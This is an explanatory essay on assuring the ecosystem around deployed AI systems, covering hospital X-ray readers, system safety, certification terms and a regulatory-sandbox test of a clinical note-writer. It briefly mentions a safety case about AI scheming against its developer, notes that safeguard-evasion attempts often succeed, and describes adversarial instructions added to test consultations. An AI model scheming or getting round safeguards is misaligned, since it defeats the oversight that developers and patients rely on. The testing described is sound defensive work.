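# Assuring the ecosystem around a deployed AI system: testbeds, data, logs, training, organisations and certification

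## The deployed system and what surrounds it

Assuring a deployed AI system means producing and communicating evidence that justifies confidence in a claim about it, most often that it is safe enough for a stated use. Some of that evidence concerns the software, and the rest concerns the *ecosystem* around it: places to test the software, data to check it against, records of what it did, training for its users, channels for reporting failures, and organisations able to act on all of these. The *developer* ("provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds an AI system or puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or a fleet operator.

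### One model, ten hospitals

In an invented example, ten hospitals have bought software from one developer to check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, pneumonia or a possible tumour. The product has several layers, though people in those hospitals would probably call all of it "the AI".

The *model* is the trained neural network, which takes in an image and outputs a number for each finding. The *AI system* is the product the developer built on the model, with code that prepares the image, a threshold above which a number triggers an alert, and a screen that outlines the suspicious area. The *deployed system* is that product in use at one hospital, where the hospital's machines supply the images and its staff respond to the alerts under its rules. The *ecosystem* surrounds the deployed system and includes organisations whose staff never enter the hospital.

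The example has one model, one AI system and ten deployed systems that differ from each other. Hospital A has new X-ray machines and a radiologist on duty all night. Hospital B takes many films at the bedside with portable machines, and overnight only a junior doctor looks at them.

Suppose hospital B misses a collapsed lung. The model may do badly on portable films because its training data held few of them. It may have given a high score that still fell below the developer's threshold. The alert may have been lost before reaching the hospital's image archive, or the junior doctor may never have learned what the outline meant. Or hospital A may have met the same fault in March and had nobody to report it to. A better model would help mainly with the first of these problems.

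The EU's AI Act distinguishes between AI models and systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that a general-purpose model under the Act is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into their products; once an integrator does so, the result is a general-purpose AI system. Evaluators have mostly focused on models. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of responsible-AI measures targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Davis and colleagues also found models and systems conflated in the literature on AI audits. For example, one team set out to audit systems that classify melanoma but measured only properties of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of real cases that it flags).

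### Who and what the X-ray reader depends on

Safe use of the X-ray reader in the ten hospitals depends on at least these parties:

- The **developer** trains the model, sets the thresholds, writes the instructions and ships updates. Nobody else knows in advance what a new version will change.
- The **hospitals** decide which patients' films go through the software, who looks at the output, and when to switch it off.
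- A **software integrator** connects the product to each hospital's image archive and worklist. Sometimes the developer does this itself.
- A **test laboratory** runs the product under known conditions, on films with a settled diagnosis.
- **Data holders**, which may be the hospitals or a national archive, control those films. Without their agreement the laboratory has nothing to run.
- The **regulator** decides whether the developer may sell the product as a medical device, and can order it off the market.
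- A **certifier** states in writing that the product, or a hospital's way of running it, meets a standard.
- The **staff** are radiologists, radiographers, the junior doctor and the technicians who keep the archive running. They are the last check on a wrong output and often the first to notice one.

The test films, version numbers, logs, training records and incident reports that pass between these parties matter as much as the parties themselves. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, gives a similar inventory for clinical AI. It includes local validation (measuring performance on the hospital's own cases) before anyone switches the software on, monitoring with a named person responsible, rules for handling changes, a way to report and investigate incidents, and criteria for suspending the system. The inventory brings together what reviewers repeatedly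 recommend, but nobody has validated it as a checklist.

England has run a larger programme similar to the invented example. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks so that 66 NHS Trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, could adopt AI for chest scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents. Every supplier had to show compliance with medical-device, data-protection and cyber-security requirements before it could bid. The ten networks chose products from only two of the sixteen suppliers that did, so much of the planned work was installing the same few approved products many times.

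The Trusts had different archives and radiology systems, so technicians often had to repeat the integration in each one. Each Trust also had its own safety sign-off, and many would not or could not process another Trust's forms. Local teams tested the software on old images, then ran it in "shadow mode", in which it processes live cases but is not yet used in care. At one site, a hazard assessment found that the hospital had no technical means of keeping untrained staff away from the AI output, because it did not control individual users' access to its diagnostic system. The managers settled on a formal training log, but recognised that a log would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change often.

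The programme had planned to start clinical use in December 2023. By November 2024 the software was live in 24 of the 66 Trusts, and by June 2025 in 43. Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues could not study daily use or effects on patients. Their study provides strong evidence of how much work it takes to turn an approved product into a working deployed system, but it does not show whether that work made anyone safer.

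Some hospitals are building parts of the surrounding ecosystem themselves. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes how one large UK teaching hospital set up a second image archive, separate from the clinical one, and linked it to software that can run AI tools from several vendors. The hospital intends to evaluate each tool there before using it with patients. In the example, a hospital like this would be deployer, data holder and test laboratory at once.

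### Assurance, testing, audit, certification, accreditation

These words name different activities, but people use them loosely, sometimes as synonyms, so a hospital may buy one when it expects another.

*Assurance* is the broadest term. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, splits it into two tasks. The first is to find out whether a system deserves trust, and the second is to get that finding, in usable form, to the people who must decide whether to rely on it. CDEI borrowed its account of how this works from accountancy, where an assurance engagement has five elements: three parties (one responsible for the thing under examination, one who examines it and one who relies on the result), an agreed subject, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a conclusion. If the board of hospital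 B hires an outside expert to judge whether the night shift can safely use the X-ray reader, the hospital's managers are the responsible party and the board relies on the conclusion. Most of the difficulty will be in setting the criteria, since somebody has to decide how many collapsed lungs the reader can miss and still be safe enough to use.

*Testing* supplies part of the evidence. In performance testing, an assessor measures the system against numerical requirements fixed beforehand. Suppose the laboratory runs the X-ray reader on 4,000 films and it flags 93% of collapsed lungs, against a requirement of 90%. The system passes, but the result applies only to that version and to similar films, and the test doesn't measure whether the junior doctor will see the alert.

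An *audit* compares what an organisation or a system does with a set of criteria and reports the differences. An auditor at hospital B might check the training log against the night rota to see whether staff followed the rule that everyone trains before using the software. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) treats audit as one element of assurance. It describes audits as looking at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tending to be punitive. Assurance also covers the processes behind the outcomes, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. Other researchers use "audit" for nearly everything that Kim and colleagues call assurance, so it is worth checking what a given auditor examined.

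Standards bodies use *conformity assessment* as the general term for showing that something meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, classifies assessments by who carries them out. When the developer tests its own X-ray reader, that is first-party assessment, even if the developer hires a consultant and controls the work. A hospital that tests the product before buying it is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of both. Assessment can cover a product, a process, a person, an organisation, or any combination of them, and a deployed system is such a combination.

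*Certification* is written assurance from an independent body that the requirements are met, as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes it. ISO publishes standards, and outside certifiers use them to issue certificates. A certificate for the X-ray reader would name a version and a standard. A certificate for hospital B would cover how the hospital runs such software, and either could exist without the other.

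*Accreditation* is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is itself competent and impartial. ANSI, the American standards institute, quotes the ISO/IEC definition in *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, which also requires "consistent operation". In the example, an accreditation body would examine the test laboratory's methods and staff but would not check chest films for signs of disease. Accreditation is generally voluntary, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily a bad one. Confusingly, hospital inspection schemes "accredit" hospitals, which in ISO's terms is certification.

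An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a top claim, such as "hospital B can safely use the X-ray reader at night", to subclaims and to the evidence for each. Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its top claim is about safety.

It must be clear which layer a claim is about, whatever form the evidence takes. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that an AI model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers had no description of the system that settled whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They inferred that DeepMind's employees would use it, but had no full account of which teams would do so, for what purposes, or under what oversight. The hospital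 equivalent would be a safety case for the X-ray reader that left unclear whether it covered the network, the product or its use on the night shift at hospital B.

### Two meanings of "AI assurance ecosystem"

The phrase can mean the infrastructure that one deployed system depends on for safe use, as in the list of parties above. It can also mean the assurance market, made up of the firms that test, audit and certify AI, together with their customers, standards and professional bodies.

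CDEI's roadmap of December 2021 is the best-known document that uses the market meaning. Its priorities were demand for and supply of assurance, standards, professional skills, regulation and independent research. Its model was cyber security, an industry that employed 43,000 people in the UK and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy in 2019. Its successor, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), uses the same meaning. It reports that the market had 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, and sets out a plan to turn AI assurance into a profession. It excludes the certification of AI products from its scope.

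The two meanings overlap. CDEI counts testbeds for self-driving vehicles, which are also infrastructure, among the new assurance services. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), covers datasets, computing power and testbeds as well as the training and certification of auditors. In *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, also defines the term broadly, to include actors, activities, tools, frameworks and flows of information. It holds that assurance matters most at the level of the system.

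Still, the choice of meaning affects the role of frontline users. In CDEI's table of actors, they communicate a system's compliance to the people it affects, so the junior doctor at hospital B receives assurance and passes it on. In the infrastructure meaning, the junior doctor is part of what an assessor has to examine. The market for assurance can also grow without much changing at hospital B, which may still have no training log. From here on, "ecosystem" has the infrastructure meaning, which includes the firms that test and certify.

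### Where the idea came from

Safety engineers had a version of this idea long before AI. In systems engineering, an "enabling system" supports another system during its life but is not necessarily delivered with it or present where it operates, according to NIST's *enabling system* entry, which follows an international standard. *Enabling System (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, lists maintenance, test and training systems among its examples. The aerospace industry has had audits of how components fit together since the 1960s, according to Davis and colleagues. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls for bringing this tradition to AI by considering full systems rather than the properties of components.

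AI assurance also draws on product certification, which fits it less well. ISO/IEC's vocabulary grew from a few terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. Participants at a workshop held on 26 May 2020 by ERCIM, a consortium of European research institutes in computing and mathematics, discussed why AI is harder to certify. In their summary of the meeting, Levin and Kunz compare a steel bar with a trained model. A bar sold as one metre long, plus or minus a millimetre, never falls outside those limits. Training a model reduces its average error but sets no hard limit on individual errors, so any single output may be wildly wrong.

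Many of the workshop participants' proposals were for shared infrastructure. They wanted a common curriculum with exercises in AI applications going wrong, perhaps leading to a European certificate for AI engineers. They suggested "data factories", experimental facilities that would give developers access to data and spread good practice. They also proposed benchmarks that public institutes would keep up to date, and AI auditors who would examine data practices much as financial auditors examine accounts. Everyone agreed that practitioners' experience of failure should be collected and taught, but many saw a general reluctance to report it because of the stigma and financial risk. They also strongly agreed that AI is almost always one part of a larger software system, and that its application is in many respects a process rather than a product.

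## Why safety is said to depend on the surroundings

If AI is nearly always one part of a larger system, how much does a test of that part reveal about the whole? Less than buyers and regulators would like, according to many safety engineers. Their argument goes like this:

1. Harm arises from interactions between the software, the people who use it, the equipment around it and the rules of the place.
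2. Every part can meet its own specification while the combination still hurts somebody.
3. So evidence about one part, however good, cannot settle whether the whole is safe.

A patient can come to harm even when the software and staff all perform as required. Suppose the X-ray reader at hospital B flags collapsed lungs as often as it did in the laboratory. The image archive delivers each alert within ten minutes, as its contract requires, and the junior doctor checks for alerts on the hour, as the night rules require. A patient X-rayed at five past two may still wait until three before anyone looks, and a collapsed lung can kill faster than that. Nobody wrote down how quickly a collapsed lung needs attention and used that to set the delivery and checking times.

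### Safety as an emergent property

The best-known version of the argument comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and the author of *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Leveson treats safety as an *emergent* property, a property of a whole that arises from how its parts interact. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, give stop-start motorway traffic as an example of emergence. The jam forms even though every car is in working order, so inspecting the cars one at a time would not reveal it. *Unsafe at any AUC* explains that an emergent property has a simple description at the level of the whole and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts.

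*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out Leveson's method and applies it to AI. The method starts from *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to an accident if conditions outside are bad enough. A collapsed-lung alert left unread is a hazard even when the patient turns out to be fine. Designers can't choose which patients come in, but they can try to keep the system out of that state with constraints such as "somebody reads every alert within ten minutes".

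Each constraint needs a person or machine to enforce it, which Leveson calls a controller. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a working model of it. The junior doctor has the goal of catching collapsed lungs, can act by calling a surgeon, and observes through the alert screen. But the doctor's mental model is inadequate if it leaves out how badly the software does on portable films. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model doesn't match the process. The controller may then do something unsafe, omit something necessary, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. At hospital B, a doctor who doesn't know about the problem with portable films would take a blank screen to mean there was no collapsed lung and skip the second look.

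Leveson also separates safety from reliability, and Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives examples of a reliable system that is unsafe and an unreliable one that is used safely. Face recognition that works perfectly does more harm than a faulty version if its owner means to persecute a minority. Weather models are often wrong, yet aviation uses them safely because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. The weather example suggests that good surroundings can make up for a mediocre component, which is the main reason to build them.

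Real AI systems have failed in ways that fit this argument. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. No component had to break for this to happen. US accident investigators, whose report Dobbe quotes, found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

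*Unsafe at any AUC* describes a quieter failure, in a model for allocating care to high-risk patients in the US. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though the developers had been worried about bias. A test of how well it predicted cost would have missed the problem completely. (The AUC in the title, "area under the curve", is a common score for that sort of test.)

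Most of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers choose an accident and trace what contributed to it, and they seldom study similar organisations that had no accident. These cases are enough to support the argument, which is only that a system can fail even when all its parts meet their requirements. But they don't show how often AI systems fail this way, compared with how often they fail because the model performs poorly.

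### Evidence from another aircraft

If safety depends on the surroundings, evidence from one setting may not hold in another. The Boeing 737 MAX is the usual example.

Boeing gave the airliner new engines, which changed how it handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, business pressure led the company to suppress many of the safety activities around MCAS. Boeing argued to regulators that the software's successful performance on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the tanker's version compared two sensors and stopped when the pilot pulled on the controls, while the airliner's version acted on a single sensor and could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing didn't tell pilots about the key differences. False sensor readings triggered the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both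 aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

Dobbe emphasises an earlier decision to bypass certain checks of how the new engines would affect the aircraft's automatic behaviour. In both accounts, the mistake was to infer that the software would work on the 737 MAX because the same software had worked on the KC-46. The two versions differed in ways that mattered, and even identical code would have run on a different airframe with different crews. An assessor who wants to reuse evidence therefore needs a list of the conditions behind the original tests, and has to check each one against the new setting. Hospital B would have to do this before relying on results from hospital A, starting with the portable machines and the night staffing.

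The crashes don't quite fit the strictest form of the argument, because each involved a component failure, a wrong sensor reading. But sensors fail fairly often, so a design in which one bad reading can take over the flight controls is unsafe even before a sensor fails.

### Three layers and a ferry

Boeing's engineers, its managers and the regulator could each have caught the problem. Burton and colleagues sort such opportunities into three layers and apply the scheme to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road.

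The software classed the pedestrian at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it restarted its prediction of where the pedestrian was going. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered that a collision was unavoidable but did not brake, because its designers had suppressed braking in that situation to keep false alarms from stopping the car. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking because it might interfere with the system under test. The designers relied on the safety driver to take over, but the driver was looking at a phone.

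| Layer | What it covers | What went wrong at Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and human factors | Design and safety analysis, and the tasks of users and operators | Designers underestimated the road environment and relied on an attentive driver as the main backup |
| Management and operations | Coordination of design, operation and maintenance, including across companies | Uber assessed the risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly |
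| Governance and regulation | Laws, standards and incentives that express how much risk society will accept | Arizona oversaw the testing of automated vehicles ineffectively |

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) uses the same layers and defines a *systemic failure* as one that comes from interactions among a system's components, or between the system and its environment. On this view, the driver's inattention resulted partly from decisions made at higher layers. That seems right, but Tempe is a weak test of the framework because analysts who look for causes at every layer will usually find them.

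Burton and colleagues also used the method to identify a problem in advance with automated lane keeping, which the UK was then preparing to allow on motorways. On Britain's "smart" motorways, a red X above a lane means that drivers must leave it. The lane-keeping regulations did not address these signs or require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the regulations and still continue under a red X, and human drivers might follow it. Testing the car against those regulations would not reveal the problem.

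DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, considers even wider surroundings. In *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)*, Glomsrud and Bach (2023) want trust to be well founded among the people, technologies, institutions and environments that depend on each other. Their example is a small electric ferry developed for Trondheim's waterways. It was not yet fully autonomous, so they imagine a later version with nobody in charge on board.

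One paper groups the parties around a ferry by how an accident would affect them. Passengers, remote operators and passing kayakers deal with the ferry directly. Developers and suppliers make it, while regulators, insurers and investors are less directly involved. Each group relies on the others for something different. Passengers rely on the makers to build a safe boat, the makers rely on passengers to use it as intended, and regulators rely on the operator to run it as approved.

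Some of the problems Glomsrud and Bach report would never show up in a test of the navigation software. In trials, passengers became uneasy when the ferry stopped on the water for no obvious reason. Potential passengers worried about crime on a boat without crew. Glomsrud and Bach worry more about too much trust than too little, since people expect newcomers to be wary and plan for it. For example, an operator who has come to rely on the ferry may start skipping the boarding checklist.

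The paper's main argument rests on two invented stories, in which a ferry succeeds when its developers involve residents and regulators early and fails when they don't. The stories illustrate the argument but don't test it. Glomsrud and Bach also call assurance "the only proven and available way" to foster the right sort of trust, and DNV sells assurance. Trust also differs from safety, since passengers can trust a dangerous boat. The useful part of the paper is its map of who relies on whom, and for what.

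### The eye clinics in Thailand

Studies of AI in ordinary use, without dramatic failures, are a better guide to everyday problems. One of the earliest looked at Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only around 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients each year. Nurses photographed the retina and sent the images away for a specialist to read, so software that could read them on the spot looked like an obvious improvement.

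The algorithm had done well on stored images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. All the images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed screening and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* places the clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken, and in a bright room the patient's pupils are often too small for a clear photograph. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist on another day,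 sometimes after a long journey. Slow internet connections also delayed results.

The model's refusal to judge blurred photographs was a sensible safety feature. But it needed better photographs than many clinics could take, and a test that uses only gradable images leaves out these cases. Window blinds might have helped some clinics more than further training of the model.

The study was small and did not measure whether patients kept their sight. Google was also studying its own product, although the unflattering results make that less of a worry. A larger study of live screening, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The software's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%, and regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The 2,412 patients referred onwards included people with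 ungradable images. So the technology could perform well in live clinics where specialists checked its work and patients it couldn't assess could be referred elsewhere.

Surroundings have mattered beyond Thailand too. A sepsis-prediction model did much worse at an outside hospital than its developer had reported, and clinicians in Kenya acted on an AI assistant's warnings more often after colleagues coached them.

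### Hazards that are best handled in the model

All these systems had one narrow job. General-purpose AI raises the question of whether some hazards come with the model wherever it goes.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, mostly deny that safety is a property of the model. They point out that a phishing email is just an email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model drafting the email never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They would put the main defences at the receiving end, such as email scanners and lists of blocked sites. Their essay is chiefly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to several other kinds of failure. They also allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever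 anyone does with them, so it makes sense to train a model to refuse to produce them.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly asking where one can assess whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe is asking where one can usefully intervene. For example, seat belts are part of the car and save many lives, but one can't determine how safe a road is by inspecting a seat belt.

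A developer can sometimes supply the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be used for good or harm. A virologist with verified credentials might then get help that an anonymous user making the same request would not. The proposal is only high-level. It combines the two approaches, since someone still has to judge which of the model's outputs are dangerous, while the identity check happens outside the model.

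Relying on the surroundings for safety stops working once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum post, notes that this removes many of the controls available after deployment. The developer has no account to suspend and no queries to review. An assessor also has no single deployer whose staff and procedures they could examine. Safety then depends largely on what the model can do and on the decision to release it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for that decision and proposes tying the degree of openness to a rigorous risk assessment.

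*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) probably offers the best way to fit these points together. In the paper, "downstream" safety is traditional safety engineering, which examines a system where it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its engineers limit its force. In a factory, the same robot would mainly endanger the technicians who service it, so the key safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. "Upstream" safety is the testing that developers of general-purpose models do for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making bioweapons, before anyone has settled on a use.

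The theft of a model's weights has been compared to an aircraft engine bursting and throwing out debris that cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers call this a "particular risk", because one failure has consequences far beyond the part that failed. No hospital could manage the risk of stolen weights by improving its own procedures.

Downstream engineers also need information that only upstream work can provide. Suppose hospital B bought a second AI tool to check the first. If both models were trained on the same films, they would probably miss the same collapsed lungs, and the hospital couldn't discover this from the instructions. Upstream developers need information from downstream too. McDermid and colleagues observe that attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time in some evaluations, while safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure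 in a million hours. How serious that gap is depends on what people are using the model for.

### Where an ecosystem ends

Another difficulty is that the surroundings have no natural boundary. Hospital B depends on its archive, which depends on a network, which depends on the electricity supply. *Unsafe at any AUC* defines an AI system so broadly that it includes cultural beliefs and "political-economic forces". This definition may fairly describe where accidents come from, but no assessor could examine everything it covers and sign a report.

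Dobbe's workable rule is to draw the boundary around the conditions for an accident that the designers have some control over. For predictive policing, the boundary would include how police collected the training data and how officers use the predictions. Institutions outside the boundary must then take responsibility for the other conditions. But on its own, the rule would give developers an incentive to control as little as possible, so someone else should also have a say in where the boundary is drawn.

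Burton and colleagues accept that the boundary depends on the purpose of the analysis. An engineer studying a car's performance might include only its sensors, computers and controls. An analysis of a whole mobility service would also cover other traffic, the emergency services and the road network. Burton and colleagues start with a provisional scope and revise it if something outside turns out to matter. At hospital B, the archive and the night rota would be inside from the start. The electricity supply could stay outside as a written assumption, at least until a power cut showed that it mattered.

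Some of what matters is also hard to measure. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) proposes that governments assess a deployer's incentives, readiness, accountability and ability to respond to new risks. He or she objects that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with an off-the-shelf tool. The objection is reasonable, but an inspector can check whether a hospital has a training log much more easily than whether it has good incentives.

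### When everyone is responsible

If safety depends on everyone, each party can blame another. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view makes responsibility "extremely messy". They suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of the model partly because that would make liability simple.

Blame often falls on whoever was closest. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a system they only partly controlled. The same thing could happen to a nurse who fails to catch a medical chatbot's bad advice. A careless version of the ecosystem argument makes this worse, because it lets a developer say that the model was fine and the hospital used it badly.

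The remedy is to share the work of safety widely while giving each decision to a named person or body. *Unsafe at any AUC* reports that organisations with strong safety records tend to do this. It also describes how managers at large internet companies agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate. Once a service has used up that allowance, its engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but the process makes this deliberately difficult. Avoiding outages is good for business, however, and companies may be slower to accept such limits where safety only costs them money.

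Dobbe adds that the organisations that develop and deploy a system are responsible for preventing foreseeable malfunctions, and that ordinary users shouldn't have to spot them. At hospital B, the developer would have to disclose the software's weakness on portable films, and a named manager would decide whether the night shift may use it anyway. The law already imposes some such duties on developers and deployers.

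### The version that survives

The strongest claims go too far, such as Dobbe's conclusion that models cannot be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. This is defensible as a point about language, since "safe" always means safe for something. But it would be a mistake to use it to decide where to focus effort, because people would then neglect hazards that no deployer can contain, such as stolen weights.

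Claiming that a deployed system is safe enough for a stated use requires evidence about both the model and its surroundings, and neither kind of evidence can replace the other. A good model can fail in a brightly lit room in Chiang Mai, and a well-run hospital can't make up for a model that misses half the collapsed lungs. McDermid and colleagues sketch an assurance case along these lines, with separate modules for the general-purpose model, the model adapted to a particular purpose and the wider system, so that different organisations could supply different parts.

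Developers can still produce useful evidence before they know who the customer is. The car industry has a procedure for analysing a part on its own, in which engineers consider how people might use it. One of the three authors advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit at each front wheel and on the rear axle, or only at the back. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. The practical answer is for the developer to state its assumptions, for example that the films come from fixed machines and that a radiologist sees every alert, and for the deployer to check whether they hold.

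Even if the modest version of the claim is true, adding safeguards around a system may not help. A second reader or an extra approval step creates new interactions, and each person may start to rely on the other to catch mistakes. Finding out whether a particular safeguard reduces harm requires trying it, preferably where a failure won't hurt a patient.

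## Testbeds and supervised trials

A *testbed* is a physical, simulated or mixed environment in which engineers can test a system repeatedly under known conditions. For example, a laboratory can run the X-ray reader on the same film before and after an update and compare the results. Hospital B can't make that comparison in routine use, because each patient is different. However, every testbed leaves out something the system will meet in use.

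### From simulation to live work

In a *simulation*, a computer model replaces everything outside the software. For a driverless car, the simulator generates the road, the other traffic and the camera images, and updates them in response to the car's steering commands. Engineers can run thousands of versions of a child stepping out from behind a van, varying the gap slightly each time, without anyone getting hurt. However, the simulator includes only what its developers thought to model.

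*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing replaces part of the simulation with real equipment. The car's own computer, and perhaps its brakes, sit on a bench and receive simulated sensor signals at the speed they would arrive on the road. This can reveal that a processor responds too slowly, which a test of the software alone would miss.

On a *proving ground*, a real vehicle drives round a closed track among dummies and staged traffic. The physics is real, but each run takes minutes and needs a crew, so engineers usually repeat only a small selection of the simulated scenarios there.

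A *replica workplace* tests how staff use a system, much as a proving ground tests vehicles. A hospital could set up a mock night shift with its actual archive software and give a junior doctor six other jobs while an alert waits on the screen. This would show, without putting patients at risk, whether the doctor knows what the outline means. However, people who know they are being watched may take more care than usual.

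*Silent running* is another name for the "shadow mode" of the NHS chest-scan programme. The inputs are real, including blurred and mislabelled films, but silent running can't show how staff would respond to the output or what would happen as a result. For example, if a car's software would have braked earlier than the human driver in a silent trial, nobody learns whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

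A *regulatory sandbox* is a legal arrangement in which a developer tries a system for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Trials in a sandbox can use any of these methods, but the meanings of the terms vary between reports. For example, the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) uses "simulation" to mean a round-table workshop in which experts talk through invented scenarios.

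### One campaign, from plan to report

One product in the Airlock, TORTUS, went through both a testbed and silent running. It transcribes medical consultations and uses a large language model to draft the clinical note. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes an account by the developer, TORTUS AI. The company ran and analysed the tests itself, with advice from the regulator.

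A campaign starts by settling the claim to be tested and the operating conditions. TORTUS's stated purpose is documentation, not diagnosis or treatment, and the health professionals who use it must review each note before filing it. But language models sometimes invent things, so the developer set out to measure how often notes contained unsupported material that might affect a clinical decision.

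Software cut each note into chunks and compared them with the transcript. Any chunk without support went to a second language model, which judged whether it could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or some other decision. If even one chunk could, the whole note was marked as out of scope. For example, one note recorded that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work. The transcript did not support this, and the error might have steered a doctor away from correctly diagnosing a lung disease.

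TORTUS AI had 493 consultations to use as test scenarios, nearly all from public research collections. In these, either doctors and medical students talked to mock patients or experts wrote the dialogue. The main analysis used 100 of the consultations. The testers added a short typed instruction to each that might cause the software to go wrong, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. They also considered varying the note template, but users have hundreds, and testing each one properly would have required a huge sample.

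The testers then ran the consultations with two safeguards switched on and off in every combination. The Shell checks the draft note against its sources and removes or rewrites whatever they don't support. The Context Guardrail screens any extra text the clinician types in.

To compare these results with the field, the developer built a silent-running pipeline. It passed 580 real consultations through the same four configurations without storing the consultations or changing the notes clinicians received.

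| Safeguards switched on | Simulated consultations: notes out of scope | Real consultations: notes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

With both safeguards on, the share of out-of-scope notes fell by more than four-fifths in the testbed but only by about half in real consultations. Anyone relying on the testbed would have expected 10% of real notes to be out of scope, but 20% were.

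The Shell worked in both settings. The Guardrail had a strong effect in the testbed but no statistically significant effect in real use. The table shows a drop from 39% to 30%, but the developer's statistical analysis used a different measure, the share of suspect chunks in each note, which barely changed (2.9% to 2.8%). The results probably differ between settings because every simulated consultation contained a troublesome instruction, while real clinicians seldom type one. The Guardrail may still be worth keeping as a defence against deliberate misuse.

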